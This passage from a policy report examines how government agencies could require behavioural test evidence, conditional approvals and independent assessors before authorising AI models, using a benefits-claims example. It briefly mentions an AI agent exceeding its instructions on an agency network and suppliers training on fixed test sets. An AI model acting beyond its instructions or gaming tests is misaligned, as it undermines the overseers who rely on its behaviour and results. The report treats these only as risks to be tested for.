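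- **Leaked test data.** Developers put images from one video into both the training and the test data. The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it trained on a person's March claim and tested on their almost identical April claim.
- **A domain wider than the data.** Developers trained and tested a model only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but intended it for all of Europe.
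- **Simulated conditions.** Instead of collecting images in some of the real operating conditions, developers imitated those conditions with filters.
- **Weak statistics.** The test set was too small for a confident conclusion, or developers used a statistical test whose assumptions didn't hold.
- **Ignored warnings.** Unusual cases revealed a systematic weakness, but the overall score looked good enough and the team carried on.
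- **Missing records.** Nobody logged when the system fell back on its backup, so nobody could trace the errors behind it.
- **An unnecessary model.** A few rules written by an expert would have done the job.

Schweighofer and colleagues don't give counts, so their list doesn't show how common each mistake is. Most of these mistakes would leave the headline accuracy looking normal, and leaked test data would make it look better, so an official who asked only for an accuracy figure would probably miss them.

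TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate is not part of an accredited scheme and is not the conformity assessment the AI Act requires. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) also points out that the company has not published the catalogue behind its first white paper, so other auditors can't apply it directly. An accreditation body that wanted consistent results from several auditors would need a public version of the catalogue.

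### A package for security authorisations

The seven items in the package below come from the proposals above and the sector rules described earlier, but the selection, the acceptance questions and the signs of weak evidence are original to this report. Only the last column lists what others have proposed or required.

| Item | Acceptance question | Sign of weak evidence | Who proposes or requires something similar |
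|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Would two people who know the benefit agree on whether a given claim is inside it? | "For processing benefit claims" | Proposed by all four groups. California requires it for driverless cars |
| Requirements with tolerances | Did the agency set each limit before it saw the scores, and link it to a harm? | One accuracy target, just below the model's score | Nessler and colleagues; Robbins and colleagues want testable requirements. The EU AI Act requires thresholds set in advance |
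| Independent test results with uncertainty | Is the upper confidence limit inside the tolerance, on cases the developers had never seen? | A percentage with no sample size | Nessler and colleagues; Hawkins and colleagues. The US medical device regulator requires performance evidence |
| Results under named shifts | Which changes did testers try, and how large can each become before the model breaks a limit? | "The model is robust" | Hawkins and colleagues want tests across the operating environment. The EU AI Act requires robustness |
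| Monitoring thresholds and responses | Who does what, and how soon, when a figure passes its threshold? | A dashboard that nobody has to read | Robbins and colleagues; Kapusta and colleagues; Hawkins and colleagues |
| Change rules | Which changes may go live without new tests, and why? | "We will retest as appropriate" | Robbins and colleagues. The US medical device regulator reviews optional change plans |
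| Incident reports | Would a wrong decision reach the official if no security control had failed? | No incidents, and no way to report one | Robbins and colleagues; Kapusta and colleagues |

The acceptance question for the operating domain is whether reasonably informed people would understand its written description in the same way. This comes from Schweighofer and colleagues' idea of an "average informed user", which they use because they accept that nobody can define a real domain mathematically. The agency could test the description by separately asking two caseworkers which of 50 varied claims are in the domain. If they disagree on ten, the description needs more work.

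An accreditation body that can't require all the evidence at once should start with the domain definition, the tolerances and the test results. Testers can't draw a random sample from an undefined domain, and a test score can't support a decision unless someone has set a tolerance to compare it with.

The package could go into the existing authorisation file. The benefits office, which answers for wrong payments, would sign the tolerances. The security official would check that the office had made a decision on every item, and that the tested version was the one going live. If the model missed a tolerance, the failure would go on the list of known weaknesses with a date for fixing it, and the office could go ahead only with a written justification. The Defense Department already handles serious security findings in much this way. These steps would prevent the situation described earlier,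 in which each office assumed the other had accepted the 4%.

### Conditional approval and new tests

An authorisation doesn't have to be a simple yes or no. The official could approve the claims-sorting model on these conditions:

- The agency uses one named version of the model, on online claims in English or Spanish.
- The income rules of 1 January still apply.
- Delivery-app claims stay below 7% of the total.
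- The benefits office sends the official the audited error rate every month.
- The approval ends after nine months.

Kapusta and colleagues similarly make assurance depend on the system staying within its scope, remaining effective and keeping its risks acceptable. They want organisations to reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. They leave the interval to each system's plan.

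The agency could base the interval on the fastest change it knows about. If delivery-app claims make up 1% of the total and grow by half a percentage point a month, they will reach 7% in a year. A nine-month approval would leave three months to test an improved model before then. The expiry date also gives some protection against changes that nobody listed, but only if renewal requires a fresh random sample rather than last year's documents.

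A first approval can be narrower still, covering only a shadow deployment. Hawkins and colleagues suggest this approach, in which the new system runs while a stable system remains in use. At the benefits agency, the model could process every claim for a month while caseworkers made all the decisions without seeing its answers. An office that handles 100 claims a day would get about 3,000 comparisons, at no risk to claimants. Caseworkers also make mistakes, so a second caseworker should examine a sample of the disagreements and a smaller sample of the agreements.

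Robbins and colleagues want the change rules to cover the operating environment as well as the system. Security change control easily misses changes in that environment. The triggers below are a synthesis.

| Change | New evidence |
|---|---|
| A retrained model or a supplier's new version | Tests of every requirement, on fresh claims |
| A new prompt, threshold, tool or document source | The regression suite, then fresh tests of any requirement the change could affect |
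| A server patch | The regression suite |
| New benefit rules | New correct answers, and tests on the affected claims |
| A new kind of claimant, or a group that passes its limit | A test on that group, while caseworkers decide its claims |
| A new language, region or benefit | A new domain and a new authorisation |
| A serious incident | Tests on similar cases, and a search for earlier ones |

Retesting also gives a bad version more chances to pass by luck, as it does under a medical device's change plan. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend two procedures that limit this risk across a whole series. In fixed sequence testing, every version is tested at the ordinary 5% significance level, but the first failure ends the series. In the fallback procedure, testing can continue after a failure. The 5% is divided among the planned versions in advance, and when a version passes, its share is added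 to the next version's.

Suppose the agency plans four versions a year and gives each a quarter of the 5%. The table shows how many clean tests are needed to support a claim that the serious error rate is at most 1 in 100, if every earlier version has passed.

| Version | Accepted risk of a false pass | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.25% | 437 |
| Second | 2.5% | 368 |
| Third | 3.75% | 327 |
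| Fourth | 5% | 299 |

If a version fails, its share is lost and the next version also needs 437 clean tests. The chance of approving any unacceptable version during the year stays at or below 5%.

The assurance case has to change along with the model. Engineers traditionally treat a case as static, according to *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), and consider the argument to have been invalid from the start if it needs revising once the system is in use. This approach doesn't suit a model whose inputs are expected to change. Denney and colleagues, who work at NASA, are developing cases that engineers update using safety indicators while the system is in operation. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend versioning a component's written assumptions along with the model, its training data and its domain.

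### Matching the demands to the harm

The full package would be excessive for many uses. The table uses illustrative figures to compare a model that sends general enquiries to the right team with one that can stop somebody's existing benefit without a caseworker.

| | Sending enquiries to a team | Stopping an existing benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | A reply comes a day late | Someone can't pay the rent |
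| Operating domain | One paragraph | A list of claim types, rules and data sources |
| Tolerance | At most 10% go to the wrong team | At most 1 in 1,000 valid benefits stopped |
| Tests | 200 past messages, with at most 12 errors | 2,995 valid cases with no errors, or more cases with a few |
| Shifts | The latest month's messages | New offices, new kinds of income and data faults, with results for each group |
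| Monitoring | Staff count misdirected messages | A weekly audit, with power to halt the model |
| Approval | Until the model or its task changes | Six months, with conditions |

Nessler and colleagues explain why the acceptable chance of failure has to be based on the harm a failure would cause. In ordinary engineering, a risk analysis often takes the chance of failure as given, but with a learned model, the organisation decides what chance it can accept and the developers then have to meet it.

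The 2,995 tests would take caseworkers about 1,000 hours. If that is too much, the agency should consider changing the system instead of weakening the test. For example, the model could recommend stopping a benefit and leave the decision to a caseworker. Hawkins and colleagues allow lighter requirements on the model when a person or an ordinary component can catch its errors, but they warn that people tend to trust automated advice. The agency could accept weaker evidence about the model only after it had measured how many of the model's mistakes its caseworkers notice.

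### The Nimrod safety case

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may collect evidence in its favour and stop looking for problems. This contributed to the deaths of all 14 people on board a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that 40% of the risks in it were not properly dealt with, including the fatal one.

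The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave Review's findings in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The original manufacturer wrote it without any input from the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft. The review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. A benefits office could make the same mistake about a model that has run for two years without complaints.

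Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe, keeping them short and easy to understand, and making the system's operators responsible for them. The benefits agency should therefore have caseworkers help write the case, since they will probably be the first to see a driveway claim.

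*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a more direct remedy, a systematic and documented search for defeaters. It also describes a counter-case, which argues that the main claim is false. At the benefits agency, someone outside the project could use the same evidence to argue that the model's error rate will exceed 5% within a year. Spending a few days on this seems worthwhile, but the practice isn't well established. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports frequently finding papers that contained part of an assurance case and no defeaters.

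Rushby (2017) reports that two NASA researchers examined 12 methods for reducing a whole case to a single confidence score and found that all of them could give implausible results. Rushby's interpretation is that the methods treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore the logic that connects it. With the driveway claims, for example, three strong documents would still produce a high score even if the assumption that links them had failed.

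### Box-ticking and tests that developers can train for

A seven-item package could easily become a checklist that people complete without thinking. Replacing the checklist with an argument doesn't solve this, because the Nimrod safety case was supposed to be an argument but also became a box-ticking exercise. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process instead of the substance.

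An official can make box-ticking harder by checking a little of the substance. For example, the official could choose one figure from the test report for the team to reproduce from the stored claims, or ten test claims for a caseworker to decide afresh. A one-page argument with links to the evidence also gives a busy official a better chance of finding a weak step. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes manual review as slow and labour-intensive, especially when a case runs to hundreds of pages.

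A different weakness of fixed tests is that their contents can influence training. If an accreditation body published a standard set of 1,000 benefit claims, suppliers would have a commercial reason to train on them, and even an honest supplier's engineers might learn what the set contained. Nessler and colleagues call the idea of certifying with a fixed test set a fallacy, because nobody could rule out that information from the set had reached the training process.

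The accreditation body could set the sampling procedure and have the claims to be tested chosen at random. After training ends, testers would draw new cases from the domain defined in writing, without showing them to the developers beforehand. The agency can still keep its fixed regression suite, but it shouldn't accept a new model on that suite alone. New cases cost more, and a small agency might reasonably share the work of checking them with others that use the same model for the same task.

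### Whether assurance cases improve decisions

MITRE (2025) ranks a well-argued assurance case above accumulated test results, and both above an unsupported assertion. This ranking is plausible, but little research supports it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" in *Safety Cases*. They work at York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious reason to judge it harshly.

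The main study on safety cases that Habli and colleagues found relied on earlier literature and on interviews with people who described their own work. Accounts of successful large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Some critics think the money would be better spent on detailed standards for each industry. Habli and colleagues add that a lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail. Few safety activities have been evaluated any better, they note, because nobody will pay to build the same aircraft twice under different rules.

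The package's contents are better supported than its format. Evaluators have found real failures, including those of the pneumonia and sepsis models, by using random samples, confidence limits and tests at new hospitals or offices. An accreditation body would therefore have good reason to require this evidence, but only a short argument with it until someone shows that longer ones help.

The accreditation body could also help test whether a written case makes officials more likely to find flaws in the evidence. Such an experiment is feasible because reviewing a file costs much less than building an aircraft. The body could plant a known flaw in 20 authorisation files, such as a test set that leaves out one kind of claimant. It would give half of its officials the evidence alone and the other half the same evidence with a one-page case, then count how many in each group found the flaw.

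## Who should test, and the case against stricter accreditation

No one is ideally placed to produce the evidence in an authorisation package. The benefits agency could rely on its supplier's tests, run its own, hire an outside firm or use results from a government laboratory. The table describes each type of tester in general terms, so a particular tester may be better or worse than described.

| Tester | Access to the model | Expertise | Independence | Knowledge of the actual use |
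|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, including training data and internal workings | Deep on the model | Low, because it wants to sell the model | Little about any one customer |
| Agency that uses the model | Usually only inputs and outputs | Knows the right answers but may lack statisticians | Higher before it depends on the model than after | The best of the four |
| Paid outside firm | Whatever the contract gives it | Varies, but testing is its trade | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Has to learn it |
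| State laboratory | Sometimes early access, by agreement | Strong in a few offices | Has nothing to sell, but its government may want the model in use | Good in its own field |

### Tests in the place of use

Suppose the agency considers replacing its claims-sorting model with a general-purpose language model. The developer reports that the model correctly answered 97% of 100,000 general questions about forms and rules, with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. The agency tries the model on 300 of its own claims and finds that it sorts 88% correctly, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The agency's test is much less precise, but it is the only one that measures accuracy on the agency's claims. Testing the model on another 100,000 general questions would make the developer's figure more precise but would not help explain the nine-point gap.

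The gap could arise because the agency's claims are harder, or because the agency defines a right answer differently, as the Michigan researchers did when they tested Epic's sepsis model. It could also come from the instructions, documents and forms that the agency adds, which the developer has never seen.

Security authorisation already follows a similar principle. Carroll (2026) explains in *Outpaced*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that an authority to operate covers people, processes and technology together, for a particular mission. The same software needs a separate authorisation if different people use it for a different mission.

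The agency can't do all the testing, though. It has limited access to the model and can't run enough tests on its own to find very rare failures. Agencies can share some of that work. If 50 agencies use one model to read income from the same tax form, one shared set of 2,995 tests would take about 1,000 hours. Each agency could then run 299 tests on its own claims, which would take 100 hours. The total is 6,000 hours, compared with 50,000 if every agency ran the larger set. However, each agency would have ruled out only failure rates above 1 in 100 for problems specific to its own claims.

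### Assessors whom the supplier pays

An outside firm may not be independent of the company it assesses. FedRAMP relies on outside firms to check cloud services, but the news organisation ProPublica found that the companies under assessment hire and pay them. It also reported that the Defense Department uses the same arrangement.

ProPublica investigated GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted in 2020 that they couldn't get the information they needed from Microsoft. The reviewer said both firms recommended the product anyway. Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Coalfire declined to answer questions. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation.

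FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they didn't want to put in official reports. This is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than the disputed account of one product, because FedRAMP would have had little need for confidential disclosures if it had trusted the official reports.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for "professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual performance expectations", and that assessors should record problems as formal findings. FedRAMP can also discipline an assessment firm. It put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation, although Kratos disagreed with the decision. Nobody disputes who pays the assessors, but ProPublica's investigation doesn't establish how often payment changes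 what they report.

The buyer wasn't independent either. The Justice Department deployed GCC High in 2020, before FedRAMP had reviewed it, and later pressed FedRAMP to approve it. Other agencies also adopted it. By late 2024 FedRAMP's reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", yet FedRAMP authorised it, largely because so much of the government already used it. The benefits agency should therefore finish its tests before it comes to depend on the model and moves its caseworkers to other jobs.

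The dispute was partly about what evidence FedRAMP wanted. Its staff spent 480 hours on the first review, mostly trying to get diagrams of how Microsoft encrypted data in transit. Microsoft's liaison complained that "there was always something missing because there was no standard". FedRAMP's reviewers replied that other large providers routinely supplied such diagrams. A similar dispute over a model's error rate would be easier to avoid if both sides agreed on the requirement and the sampling method before testing.

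An accreditation body could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the assessor itself and paying it from a fee charged to all suppliers. It could also require the assessor to send its raw results to the agency and the supplier at the same time. These measures seem sensible, but how much they would improve tests of AI models is unknown.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government has begun to test some models itself, for a different purpose. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary programme to measure the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. National security agencies build a classified benchmark, and a model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such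 a model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

These tests measure how well a model can hack, not how reliably it behaves. A model with no hacking ability could still pay thousands of invalid claims. The results would matter more to an agency that planned to give an agent access to its network, because an agent that was good at hacking could do more damage if it exceeded its instructions. The agency would still need a separate test of how often the agent exceeded them.

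The government has made little of this public:

- On 3 August, a White House official said that the tests were final. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official did not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report results.
- Later that month, the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) discussed the agency's key role in the programme but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.
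- In October, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the order contained no public definition of a covered frontier model and no established criteria for trusted partners.

None of these accounts reports a result for any model, so an agency relying on them alone could not use the programme as evidence, even about hacking.

The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Candidates include a MITRE centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final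 decision.

This would solve the problem of who pays for assessment better than FedRAMP does. However, the centres depend on government sponsors, who may have their own reasons to want a model approved or restricted. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The proposal is about cyber capabilities, but similar centres could test general reliability. They would still need caseworkers to tell them which benefit decisions were right.

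### The federal contract clause

An agency can also use its contract to get better access to a model. In autumn 2026 GSA issued a clause for purchases of large language models. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that agencies could use the clause immediately, before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into or comes out of it. The clause would cover a chatbot that drafts letters to claimants, but probably not the original claims-sorting model.

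The clause does little to guarantee performance. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that it requires the supplier to use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty. A supplier could make reasonable efforts and still deliver a model that gets 12% of claims wrong, so an agency would have to write its own limit if it wanted an enforceable one. Suppliers must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, but a rise in wrong answers would not clearly count as one.

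The clause is more useful on testing. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that it combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer, and recommends that private companies copy this. Under the clause, the benefits agency could run its regression suite before the old model was withdrawn. The clause also takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, which might help where a supplier's standard terms restrict benchmarking.

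Some of the testing provisions have a political purpose. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and suppliers must provide related documents and testing methods on request. The government also reserves the right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content".

Companies had objected strongly to earlier drafts. The critics included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, and one complaint was that the drafts might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA made some of the changes that industry groups wanted (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

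Reactions to the final version were warmer but still mixed. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement but warned that an administration could interpret the accuracy wording broadly to push a political agenda. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thought parts of the clause could still make it harder for companies to enter the government market. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. This is also a practical problem for testers, who can't measure compliance with a phrase that informed people interpret differently.

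### Delay

The most serious objection to stricter accreditation is that authorisation is already too slow. Carroll describes an internal survey by a cybersecurity firm in which authorisation took up to 36 months for some of the 20 projects. One defence programme found that the officials able to grant authorisation had backlogs of more than a year. Delay can also be dangerous. A former intelligence officer described critical software fixes that sat waiting for authorisation, and believed that software problems had caused civilian deaths. If every model also needed a behavioural package, useful systems might wait even longer.

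There is good evidence of delays in authorisation, but poor evidence of how long they are. Carroll looked for government-wide figures on how long authorisation takes and found none, either for the whole process or for its stages. Nobody can therefore say with confidence how much time behavioural evidence would add.

Carroll reports that a disproportionate share of the time for a first authorisation goes on the early stages, such as finding an official with the right authority, getting access to document portals and learning what that official expects. Every project in the survey that took more than a year cited unclear or inaccessible expectations as one cause of the delay. By comparison, two caseworkers could check 299 claims in just over a week, and ten could check 2,995 in two and a half weeks.

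Behavioural requirements could still make matters worse if they were vague. Carroll cites a government audit that found three of five weapons programmes had no cybersecurity process requirements in their contracts at award. Some relied on phrases such as "comply with the RMF", and contractors said they couldn't tell from these what the government wanted. A requirement to "show that the model is trustworthy" would be just as unclear. Carroll recommends publishing the most important security controls in advance, and an accreditation body could do the same with its behavioural questions.

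### Models that change faster than reviews

Even a quick review may finish too late. OpenAI announced the authorisation of a service whose most powerful models included GPT-5.5, and 14 weeks later GPT-5.6 was in government use. A six-month review of GPT-5.5 would have ended after many users had switched to a newer model. Katie Arrington, then the Defense Department's acting chief information officer, made the same complaint about security approvals, which she called "a snapshot in time" of software that keeps changing.

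Security officials have partly solved the problem of having to approve every new version of software. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained a continuous authorisation, which approved its process for developing and checking software instead of each version. An agency could apply the same approach to model behaviour by using a change control plan like those for medical devices.

This has limits. Carroll points out that continuous authorisation made updates faster but did not make the first approval easier to get. Automation also helps security more than behavioural testing. GSA (2025) expected the AI services it prioritised to be able to meet the requirements of a FedRAMP 20x pilot within two months, partly through automated checks. A computer can check a server's settings every hour, but caseworkers still have to decide which answers are right on new claims. If a supplier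 changes its model every month, the agency may have to skip some versions.

### Cost to small suppliers

A fixed cost is a greater burden for a small supplier. A $40,000 behavioural test would take 0.4% of a $10 million contract but 8% of a $500,000 one. Carroll reports that new companies already compete with established programmes for officials' attention, and that some agencies wanted new cloud services but would not sponsor them because of the cost. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens in its comments on a draft of GSA's clause.

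The same concern arises in the debate over frontier developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require these developers to undergo outside testing and risk assessments and would place evaluators inside their companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

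That risk exists whenever large companies help write the rules, whatever their motives. It is a reason to look closely at who bears the cost, but it doesn't make outside test results less informative.

One response is that a company that can't meet a basic standard shouldn't sell to the government. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said this about companies that claim they lack the resources to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly. This is fair for serious security flaws, but it would be harsh on a small supplier whose model only sends enquiries to the right team.

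A better response is for the agency to pay for tests where the model is used. It already has the past claims and the caseworkers, which a small supplier lacks. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, and agencies may resist. ProPublica notes that the government arranged access to ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. A manager who has paid $1 for a model may find it hard to justify 100 hours of testing, even though a wrong payment costs the same whatever the model's price.

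### Human error

Critics can also point out that without the model, people make the decisions, and they make mistakes too. Suppose 2,000 claims a month should go to review, and caseworkers wrongly pay 6% of them while the model would wrongly pay 4%. Each month of delay in deploying the model would then cause 40 additional wrong payments, and a six-month accreditation process would cause 240. An official who refused the model because 4% sounds high would be keeping the caseworkers' higher error rate.

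This is a strong argument when the figures are known. Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes is good evidence that an automated system can do better than people, but it isn't evidence about benefit claims. If the agency's caseworkers actually made such mistakes 3% of the time, the model would add 20 wrong payments a month. The agency has to measure the model's and the caseworkers' error rates on the same claims, which it can do in a shadow deployment.

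The type of error also matters. A model that misreads a new kind of income may do so in every office at once, while caseworkers are more likely to disagree with one another and notice the problem. Human errors can be systematic too. For example, a regional office may be too lenient for years. The comparison should therefore cover each group of claimants as well as the average, and the accreditation body should ask for the human error rate whenever people currently do the job.

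### Separate test offices

The last objection is that model behaviour matters but a security official is the wrong person to judge it. Carroll's report supports this. Assessors often lack the skills to evaluate even familiar technology, and some ask for documents about physical hardware when the system runs in the cloud. Assessing a model's training data takes expertise that has little to do with completing a security file. An official also takes a personal risk by approving a system, since it may later be breached, but faces no consequences for delay. Letting that official reject systems over their error rates could add another reason to refuse approval.

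The Defense Department's division of labour is therefore sensible in principle and compatible with the package described earlier. A separate test office can run the behavioural tests, as long as the security official confirms that whoever is responsible for the mission has accepted the results.

A separate office would also face pressure to move quickly. In 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, listed test and evaluation, along with authorisation, among the areas where barriers are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He was treating slow testing as a danger in itself, though his statement alone does not waive any test.

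Congress has also acted against delay. According to Carroll, a provision of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires deadlines for authorisations, a way to appeal, written reasons for delays and reports to Congress twice a year. These rules give officials a reason to decide faster, but it is too early to tell how well they will work. An equivalent rule for behaviour would require anyone who approved a model without test results, or after it had failed a test, to give written reasons.
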